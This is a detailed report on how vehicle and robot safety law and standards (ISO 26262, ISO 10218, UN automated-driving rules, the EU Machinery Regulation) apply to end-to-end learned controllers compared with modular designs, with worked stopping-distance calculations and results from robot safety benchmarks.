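The duty to investigate is probably the hardest one for the maker of an end-to-end system to meet. Suppose a car brakes late for a pedestrian, and the maker has to report the event and correct the cause. With a single network, engineers may find what triggered the failure without finding a part to repair. The rules don't require the maker to trace the cause to a component, but an authority could reasonably refuse to accept retraining as a correction unless the maker shows that the new version has not become worse elsewhere.

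The clause on describing failures favours a design with a separate checker or a separate set of sensors over both a plain chain of modules and a plain network. A second computer running the same network, as in a Tesla, provides redundancy but not a diversity of systems. The same is true of two copies of one detector in a modular stack.

Compliance with traffic law is also harder to check in a learned network. The draft GTR requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the place where it drives. A programmer can give a hand-written planner a different set of rules for each country, and an assessor can read them. A network that learned from human drivers may also have learned their habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Its maker has to show by testing that it follows the local rules, or add a check that enforces them.

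Simulation requirements are a smaller difference between the two designs. Simulated tests of a separate planner need only realistic movement, but every simulated test of a single network also needs realistic images, so the network's maker has more limits of the simulation to document.

Japan has now asked whether the rules should treat end-to-end systems separately. In a paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it grants that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It worries that people can't see how the network reaches a decision, that failures may be hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may not find the root cause. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then amend the rules if necessary. The next phase of the UN work runs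 until 2028, so no such requirement is imminent. The Japanese government has also enlisted the software company Tier IV to work on traceable end-to-end AI, according to Autonomous Vehicle International's *Japanese government enlists Tier IV to develop an open data set*.

Until then, two authorities could read the same safety case for the same network and ask for very different amounts of evidence. Britain pointed out in October that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UN is preparing a guidance document that should reduce these differences.

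Britain has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle it goes into, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. Companies like Wayve, which sells its driving system to several carmakers, could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for each model. Britain also lists three difficulties: the requirements are hard to split between supplier and carmaker, either might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. These problems concern the interface between the driving system and the car, so they arise even if the system is end-to-end.

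### Following one requirement through ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, engineers must trace each safety requirement to the software units that implement it, and each unit to the tests that verify it. The trace has to work in both directions, so that an assessor can pick a piece of code and find out which hazard it helps prevent.

Engineers first grade the hazard of a driverless car failing to brake for a pedestrian in a city. Severity is in the highest class because a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h may well die. Exposure is also in the highest class because pedestrians are nearby during much of the car's driving. Controllability is in the worst class because nobody is at the wheel to correct the car. Together these ratings give ASIL D, the strictest integrity level. If the car had a driver, and engineers could show that at least 90% of drivers would avoid the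 harm, the level would fall to ASIL C. At 99%, it would fall to ASIL B.

Next, engineers turn the goal into numbers. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop once the brakes act. That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes act.

| Step | Modular stack | Single network |
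|---|---|---|
| Vehicle requirement | Stop for a pedestrian who appears 25 metres ahead | The same |
| Time allowed | Detector 0.4 s, planner 0.2 s, brakes 0.2 s | Network 0.6 s, brakes 0.2 s |
| Planning software | A function that compares the pedestrian's distance with the stopping distance | None that anybody wrote |
| Test of that software | A pedestrian 19 metres ahead must produce a request for full braking | None possible |
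| Recognition software | Code that multiplies and adds arrays of numbers | The same kind of code |
| Where the trace stops | At the detector's learned parameters | At the parameters of the whole network |

Neither design lets engineers trace every requirement to the code that meets it. In the modular stack, they can trace a requirement through the planner to a few lines of code and a test that fails if the formula is wrong, but in the detector they can trace a requirement only to code that multiplies arrays. Even if that code is correct, whether the car recognises a pedestrian depends on millions of learned parameters, and no requirement can be assigned to any one of them.

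The usual measures of test thoroughness stop working at the same point. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 strongly recommends tests that exercise every branch in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. A typical detector's code has few branches that depend on what is in the picture, so a single photograph of an empty road could exercise most of it. Nearly complete coverage would then be almost no evidence that the detector recognizes pedestrians.

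The two designs differ in how much of the car's behaviour engineers can trace to requirements. In both, they can't trace how the car recognises a pedestrian, but in the modular stack they can still trace how it decides to brake. An end-to-end car can meet a good deal of ISO 26262, because engineers can still trace requirements for the cameras, the chips, the brakes and the software that runs the network. A modular stack loses most of its traceability advantage if its planner is also a neural network, which is easy to overlook because its block diagram looks the same.

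ISO 26262 also lets engineers split an integrity level between redundant elements. If two elements can each meet an ASIL D requirement independently, engineers can, for example, develop both to ASIL B, or one to ASIL D and the other under ordinary quality management. The detector and planner in a modular stack do not qualify, because neither can stop the car without the other. The rule does help the doer-checker pattern, provided the checker is independent.

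ISO 26262 favours designs with traceable parts, and favours designs with independent safeguards even more. A car that complies isn't necessarily safer around pedestrians, because a detector that misses people in dark coats can still comply.

### The standards that start where the trace stops

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, mainly by having engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a dark coat at dusk. They test the known conditions and gather evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough. The method also works for a single network, because engineers can test dusk and dark coats on the whole car. The analysis is easier with modules, because engineers can ask what would defeat the camera, then the detector, then the forecast, and find triggers they would probably miss when looking at the car as a whole.

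ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including their data, training and monitoring. The requirements on a road-sign detector depend on which errors the rest of the car can tolerate. An end-to-end network does nearly all of the driving, so the requirements on it are nearly the requirements on the whole car. Deriving requirements this way still works, but the step from "drive safely" to requirements that a data set can satisfy is much larger.

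ISO/TS 5083 covers the complete driving system. The contents list of a draft that ISO published includes defining the feature, setting criteria for acceptable risk, deriving safety requirements, and applying other standards. The standard suits a safety case that starts from the whole vehicle, such as Wayve's.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, is essentially a list of matters that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, and it calls for an independent assessment of that safety case. It doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. For each required item, the author has to provide an argument or explain why the item can't apply to the product. The maker of an end-to-end system could truthfully write that it has no interface between perception and planning to analyse, but would still have to provide an argument about the hazards that such an analysis is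 meant to find.

A company can use all five standards together, but neither design avoids the work of meeting them. A modular developer writes more requirements and interface documents under ISO 26262, while an end-to-end developer needs more evidence about data and whole-vehicle behaviour under the other four.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted type approval for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an end-to-end system that a driver must supervise. A supervised system faces a different test from a driverless one. The relevant rule is UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". RDW also stresses that a car using Tesla's software is not self-driving, and that the driver remains responsible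 and must be able to take over immediately.

The existing rules didn't cover everything the software does, so Tesla also relied on Article 39 of the EU's approval law. *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (heise) explains that this article lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements and that the programme included over 4,500 track scenarios.

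According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistics. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report every month instead of every year.

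This evidence covers the whole system, and the published explanation does not depend on how the software works internally. Like Tesla's own figures, the evidence measures the software and the driver together. That is the right test for a supervised product, but it can't support a claim that the network could drive alone.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW does not define. The distance is also short for judging the risk of death. At the US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause roughly 0.16 deaths over that distance (about 15 million miles), so one would expect no deaths even from a system several times worse than an average driver.

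RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. The American investigations into how the software handles red lights and poor visibility therefore don't directly show a defect in the European version, and Tesla's figures from billions of mostly American miles don't show that the European version is safe.

In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. The software may now exceed a speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², the braking distance from the highest speed falls from 31 to 17 metres. An assessor can check a simple output limit like this without knowing anything about the network. The product has also been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, and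 RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

Approval for the whole EU requires a vote in which at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, agree. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) counted seven national approvals in October besides the Dutch one, and reported that a Reuters investigation found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims. Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval the same month, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, put the count at 12 states after Italy's endorsement in November. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

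The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has been the most persistent critic. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it objects that a committee could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one country's approval. It has also asked RDW whether anybody tested the system in other member states, and how well the system detects a driver holding something in one hand. Both questions are fair, and the second matters most for an end-to-end system. When nobody can inspect how the network decides, the main safeguard is an attentive driver, so the safety case depends on the system that monitors the driver.

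### Driverless cars in four jurisdictions

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon. For a driverless vehicle, Tesla would need a safety case that does not rely on a driver to correct the system, so it could not simply carry over its Dutch approval.

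Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates self-driving vehicles in three stages. A vehicle first needs type approval, where the UN rules will matter most. It then needs authorisation, which requires passing a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. After that, a regulator monitors it in use, and ministers must assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year. Secondary legislation has yet to settle much of the detail.

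The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles behind that test, describes safe driving largely through behaviour. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. This approach is neutral between designs because it doesn't depend on how the controller works internally. However, a behavioural test for a network needs to cover far more situations than a human driving test. An examiner who watches a person drive for forty minutes can assume that they would recognise a child lying in the road, because nearly all people would, but it isn't safe to assume this of a network.

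The United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. Makers certify their own vehicles against standards that federal law requires to be objective, and NHTSA can investigate and press for recalls afterwards. No federal official has to accept a safety case before an ordinary car with an end-to-end driving system goes on sale. However, states can require permits, and vehicles that don't meet the existing standards may need an exemption. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) sets out reporting duties for both driverless and supervised systems.

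The GTR does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and must give notice if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

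American carmakers have objected to making the safety case a legal requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported adopting the GTR, but argued that regulating a company's internal processes does not set a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. The objection has some merit, since a company can follow audited procedures and still produce a network that drives into kneeling people. But the Alliance also wants objective, repeatable tests, and a maker can train a network until it passes any fixed list of those. A safety case at least requires the maker to explain why passing the tests is enough.

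China helped develop the UN rules and is writing a national regulation based on the draft GTR. Its representative said the national regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. These could affect a maker of end-to-end systems more than the UN text does, but the minutes don't list them.

### How safe the law requires a driver to be

The UN rules require the system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Critics find these requirements too weak, for reasons that apply to every design.

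One objection is that "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, which leaves open who decides. A maker, an insurer and a parent whose child walks to school could all agree that a car should be free from unreasonable risk but disagree about which cars are. Comparing the system with a human driver does not settle the matter, because makers explain for themselves how they apply the comparison under the guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They may use a model of a driver or a set of good behaviours, and neither method counts as better.

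Another objection is that "careful and competent" is a low standard for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Several respondents told the Department for Transport that it was unambitious. If 10% of human driving were careless or impaired and caused half of all injury crashes, careful drivers would do 90% of the driving and cause the other half. Their crash rate would be 0.5/0.9, or 56% of the average. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was about 18% of its human benchmark. On these figures, a car with three times Waymo's crash rate could still meet the standard.

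The government replies that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average one, and that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms. It also argues that requirements beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. The Alliance adds that an absolute duty not to cause collisions does not account for blocked sensors, unpredictable people and stopping distances. It would prefer to use unreasonable risk as the test throughout.

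The reply is convincing against a demand for zero collisions, since no controller can stop for somebody who steps out half a metre ahead. It is weaker against a demand for a numerical target, because Zoox and Waymo both compare themselves with numerical human benchmarks. A regulator could therefore require each maker to state its target and current estimate, even if the law set no figure. The argument about delay also works only if the vehicles are safer than the driving they replace, which the safety case is meant to establish. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation, sensibly calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

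The vagueness of "unreasonable" could eventually affect which design makers choose. Authorities may come to treat a risk as unreasonable when a maker could have removed it at modest cost. If independent checkers become cheap and common, the maker of an end-to-end system without one would have to explain why, even though no clause requires a checker. The maker of a modular system whose planner receives only boxes and labels could also have to explain why the system discards other information.

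## How robot safety standards treat learned controllers

Industrial robots have had an independent checker for decades, although vehicle law doesn't yet require one. A few certified safety functions are separate from the software that performs the task. They can stop the robot or limit its speed or force, and the task software can't override them.

In the warehouse robot, a certified laser scanner would measure the distance to anything nearby. A certified safety controller would read the scanner and apply the brakes if somebody came too close, whatever the VLA was commanding. The certificate covers the scanner, the safety controller, the brakes and the connections between them. An assessor can examine these without knowing whether a fixed program, a modular stack or a single network chooses the robot's movements.

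This is the doer-checker pattern, and it suits factory robots because they can usually stop safely and the scanner only needs to detect that something is there, without identifying it. The end-to-end policy benefits most, because for this hazard the assessor doesn't need the traceable planner that the maker of a modular stack could show.

A certified stop doesn't make a policy good enough for factory work. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scored 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped with the scoring, which the researchers checked against expert judgements.

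### What ISO 10218 requires

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, applies to robot manufacturers, and Part 2 applies to the integrators who install robots in workplaces. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the previous one from 2011. The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the robot. For example, even a slow, light arm may be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

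The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving structure of at most 10 kilograms, applies at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is in Class II, which would include almost any arm fast enough for warehouse picking. Safety functions must generally reach PL d or SIL 2 in Class II, but only PL b or SIL 1 in Class I. The 2011 edition set PL d or SIL 2 for all robots.

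The PL scale comes from ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. PL d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL b less than one per 100,000. These figures count only faults, not cases where a working sensor fails to recognise a person, so PL d is not equivalent to the warehouse robot's target of at most one strike per million hours. Leaving out those cases matters little for a laser scanner, which responds to a kneeling person much as it does to a standing one, but they are the main risk with a learned detector.

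Several of the safety functions added in 2025 suit learned controllers. One limits the robot's stopping distance. With a fixed program, an integrator can run the fastest movement and measure the stopping distance. Nobody can list all the movements a VLA might make, so a certified limit that holds for every movement is more useful with a VLA than with a fixed program.

The 2025 edition also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people and robots that share a workspace. It describes two main ways to protect people from a robot that moves by itself. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. In power and force limiting, contact is acceptable if the force and pressure stay below limits for the body part involved. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula for the separation distance is now in a binding annex. The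 contact limits for 29 body regions are still in an advisory annex, but integrators must now measure the forces and pressures.

Predictable controllers are easier to test under the measurement rule. An integrator has to choose the points where contact would be worst, and a fixed program passes each point at a known speed. A vision-language-action model (VLA) might reach any point at any speed the safety functions allow, so the integrator has to test at the limits those functions set. If the limits are low enough to make every contact acceptable, the arm may be too slow to be useful. A modular planner with written speed rules is easier to test than a VLA if a certified function enforces the rules.

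ISO 10218 doesn't cover the whole warehouse robot. The table of legal requirements in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, marks hazards caused by a machine's mobility as "Not covered". Those hazards need a separate standard, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. The separation formula is still useful for calculating how much room the robot needs.

### The separation distance for the warehouse robot

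The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the formula in this form:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, *T* is the reaction time and *a* is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. The next two terms are the distances the robot travels while it reacts and while it brakes. *C* allows for measurement errors and for any part of the body that gets close before the sensor detects it.

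If the system doesn't measure how fast the person is moving, the engineer has to assume 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in the machinery standard ISO 13855. The warehouse robot again has a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². Suppose its scanner is at shin height and detects legs. An outstretched arm could be much closer to the robot than the legs are, so let *C* be 0.85 metres.

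| Version of the robot | Person walks | Robot travels | *C* | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 2.08 m | 1.20 m | 0.85 m | 4.13 m |
| Speed limited to 0.6 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.30 m | 0.85 m | 2.27 m |
| Brakes twice as hard | 1.28 m | 0.83 m | 0.85 m | 2.96 m |
| Reacts in 0.1 s | 1.76 m | 0.90 m | 0.85 m | 3.51 m |
| Sensor detects hands, so *C* is 0.1 m | 2.08 m | 1.20 m | 0.10 m | 3.38 m |

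The result for the original design is almost a metre more than the earlier 3.15 metres, mostly because the earlier figure did not include the reach of an outstretched arm. The person's movement accounts for half of the distance, and the robot can reduce that half only by stopping sooner.

Small arms need much less room because they stop quickly. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates that a light arm moving at half a metre per second needs about 0.8 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. That arm needs 0.236 metres, not counting any allowance for reaching hands or for error in locating the person.

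Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find the robot's maximum permitted speed at a given distance. When the warehouse robot is 2 metres from somebody, it may approach at up to 0.44 metres per second. At 1.33 metres it must not approach at all, because the person could cover the remaining distance while the robot was still reacting. A packer standing a metre from the delivery point would therefore prevent the robot from delivering a bin.

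### Why makers want learned perception in the safety function

This limit slows work down. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 75% of German system integrators said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The integrators named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute IPA tried to recover some of the lost time in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software replayed their paths against different sizes of protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops the robot. With a smaller field, passers-by trigger fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. In one cell, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744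 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the cells, though two cells are too few to show what other factories would gain.

The camera recommended changes to the field but never controlled the robot, and a safety engineer reviewed each recommendation before anyone changed the field. A perception error could make the advice worse but couldn't disable the certified scanner. The two companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell without these limits, and no other company agreed to take part. Companies were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment.

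Perception inside the safety function could save much more time. If a camera system could establish that the person 2 metres away was moving towards the warehouse robot at no more than 0.8 metres per second, and would not speed up before the robot stopped, the robot could approach at 0.82 metres per second instead of 0.44. Bajrami and colleagues report that a laboratory method that continuously adjusted its safety zones cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some robots can keep working about 0.2 metres from a person if they measure the person's pose continuously. The barrier-function filter built on ISO 10218 also relies on such measurements.

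A modular stack has an advantage here because its person detector already outputs positions in metres. The maker could try to certify the detector and leave the planner outside the safety function. The VLA has no such output, so its maker would probably have to add a separate detector. In both cases, the safety claim would then depend on the detector.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A two-legged robot that loses power may fall over, whereas a wheeled one rolls to a halt or brakes. If a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet. The safe response would be to crouch or sit down, which needs power, working sensors and a controller that can keep the robot balanced.

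If a learned network keeps the robot upright, the safety stop depends on that network, so the safety function is no longer independent and the safety case has to include the network. The maker of a modular humanoid can separate balance from the task and seek certification for a small controller that makes the robot crouch. A single policy that commands every joint doesn't separate the two. The maker could add a separate crouching controller, but it would have to take over from any posture the policy had reached, perhaps with one foot in the air and a heavy bin in the robot's hands.

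ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, the draft was at stage 30.20, when the responsible committee comments on it, and still had to go through the enquiry and approval stages. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is planned. Both parts will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

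China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. They also recommend that the robot update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least 50 times a second. An official at the centre that led the drafting of the motion standard says the set does not restrict companies' choice of technical approach, so neither a modular stack nor a single network has a formal advantage. The speed limit makes a collision with a walking robot gentler, but a falling robot could still hit somebody at much more than 0.5 metres per second.

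In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report that on 2 December China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry is only proposing to write these standards, so it is too early to know whether they will set conditions on learned control. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that humanoid research has been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

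### Homes

ISO 10218 excludes household products and service robots that deal with the public. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, and its revision covers service robots more generally. The hardest problem in a home is that people want the robot to come close, for example to hand them a cup, which it can't do if it must stay 1.33 metres away.

A home robot therefore has to rely mainly on power and force limiting. A certified force limit works with any controller, just as a certified scanner does, but it protects people only from the pressure of the robot itself. A robot holding a kitchen knife can injure someone at a force that would be harmless if it were holding a sponge. The robot's operational design domain (ODD) is also much wider than a warehouse robot's, since it includes children, pets and untrained visitors. No fixed distance or force is safe for every object and person,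 so more of the safety claim depends on the software that decides what the robot does.

### Tasks that succeed unsafely

Tests of robot policies usually count only whether the robot finished the task. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, also measured how it got there. They ran 24 policies on existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks, and checked each run against up to eight kinds of rule:

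- contact between the arm and furniture;
- contact between the held object and furniture;
- the highest contact force anywhere, with a limit of 200 newtons for all three contact rules;
- movement of an object the robot was not meant to move, by more than 5 millimetres;
- tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees;
- letting an object slip in the gripper;
- excessive torque in a joint;
- the arm hitting itself.

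A rule applies only where it makes sense. For example, the tilt rule is switched off when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the policy, and greater skill didn't reduce that share much. One policy succeeded in 43.1% of its attempts and another in 81.9%, but nearly half the successes of each were unsafe. The second policy therefore completed about 38 tasks unsafely in every 100 attempts, compared with 20 for the first.

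These simulated scenes contain no people, so an unsafe run means rough or careless handling, not an injury. Fan and colleagues used the 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066 as an approximate stand-in, and the simulator's contact forces may be inaccurate. Some tasks may also be impossible to complete without breaking a rule. In the task of moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke one. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

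Certified functions would catch only some of these violations. A force limit could address hard contact, but it wouldn't stop the robot from tipping a cup of coffee over somebody. Even with hard contact, a stop triggered by excess force could easily come too late. In runs that broke a force limit, the longest excess typically lasted one control step in the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen, at most about a fifth of a second. Tilted and displaced objects usually stayed that way for dozens of steps, so a slower monitor would have time to react, though perhaps not before a drink spilled.

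The results also provide training data. Fan and colleagues trained one policy on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This training is particularly helpful for an end-to-end policy, which has no separate planner where developers could add a rule about tilting.

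### The same movement with a different object

A robot can handle objects gently and still cause serious harm. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need nearly the same movement but have different consequences. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one task and on a cooktop in the other. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, which draw partly on ISO 13482 and include fire, electricity, chemicals and harm to people.

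The design separates good judgement from clumsiness. If a robot fails to put the power bank on the cooktop, it may have recognised the danger or dropped the power bank. If it succeeds with both the tray and the cooktop, it has the skill but not the judgement. The researchers also recorded whether each run reached a point just before the harm became irreversible. When told to push an object into a power socket, the NORA policy completed the task in 34% of runs but reached that point in 62%, so its low completion rate made it look safer than it was.

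Training policies only on safe tasks made them better at both the safe and the dangerous task in each pair. The researchers confirmed this on a real arm controlled by π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, using harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for a baby. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to the mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the dangerous ones.

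The researchers then added an equal number of examples in which the robot refuses a dangerous instruction. Dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 2 in 500 trials (0.4%), though the true rate could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. The robot remained about as good at the safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look or sound alike, so the policy may have learned to recognise particular dangerous scenes without learning what makes them dangerous.

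A separate vision-language model that judged each instruction had different weaknesses. In simulation it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it missed every property hazard, a category that includes throwing away valuables. It also raised false alarms on a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. A company that used both safeguards would have to test whether they miss the same cases.

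Distance and force limits can't distinguish between the two cases in such a pair, so the usual certificate doesn't help with an end-to-end policy here. The designers of a modular stack could write a rule against handing blades to children, and an assessor could read it. As with Kim and colleagues' guardrail for the hot pan, the rule would work only if the perception system identified both the blade and the child.

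### Putting AI inside the safety function

Lost productivity and the hazards of handled objects both give makers a reason to put AI inside the certified function. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, addressed this in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report grades AI by its role, from making decisions within a safety function to being so well separated that it can't affect safety. It also grades AI by whether existing functional safety methods can cover the technology. For collisions, a VLA behind a certified scanner belongs near the separated end of the role scale, and a learned person detector that triggers the brakes belongs at the other end.

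TR 5469 is guidance, so a company can't certify a product against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Until assessors have an accepted way to judge how often a network fails to recognise a person, an end-to-end policy with a separate, conventional scanner is much easier to approve than a modular stack that relies on its own learned detector to protect people.

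In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype meant to reach PL d with learned perception. Two inexpensive computer chips each process camera images and decide independently whether to stop the robot. Each chip also monitors the other's voltage and a regular signal showing that the other's software is running. The design is intended to meet Category 3 of ISO 13849, which requires that no single fault disable the safety function.

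In 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the prototype's longest delay from camera to decision was 58 milliseconds. It detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in voltage in 38, but it took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the researchers set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. In that time, the warehouse robot and a person walking towards it would close a gap of 6.2 metres. The second chip can provide protection only while it is receiving good images.

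Two chips that run the same network can both miss the same person, as with Tesla's paired computers. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the system misses somebody, so a safety case could cite their results for claims about hardware faults and timing, but not for the claim that the robot stops for people. They do not claim certification.

A more basic problem is that Huang and colleagues' rule for the minimum distance leaves out how far the person walks while the robot brakes. The rule, which they derived from the text of ISO 13849 with help from a language model, multiplies the closing speed by the electronic delay and adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the warehouse robot, it gives about 1.3 metres. The standard separation formula gives 2.5 metres with the same delay, even before adding the allowance *C*. If the chips used this rule, they would enforce too short a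 distance, however quickly they worked. Huang and colleagues do say that engineers must verify the formulas, and a careful engineer would catch the omission.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, treats learned safety components separately. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, wholly or partly, through machine learning, as well as such systems built into a machine if they perform a safety function. This assessment is required even if the maker declares that it has followed a standard.

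The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it is less clear whether it covers a detector whose training ended before sale. ISO 10218 already makes a detector like this easier to defend, because it requires makers to protect safety settings with measures such as checksums, short codes that reveal any change in the data. A maker could use the same technique to show that a network's parameters are still the ones an assessor examined, but a network that updates itself would fail this check because its parameters change.

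Following ISO 10218 won't automatically satisfy the new regulation. The European edition of Part 1 maps its clauses to the old directive, according to BSI, so makers need a new mapping before they can rely on the standard in the same way under the regulation.

The rule on self-evolving components applies only to systems that perform safety functions, so it does not cover an end-to-end policy that performs none. The maker of the warehouse robot could use a VLA without triggering the rule if a conventional certified scanner performed the safety function. If the maker replaced the scanner with a camera network that kept learning, it would need the independent assessment, even if a traceable modular planner controlled the rest of the robot.
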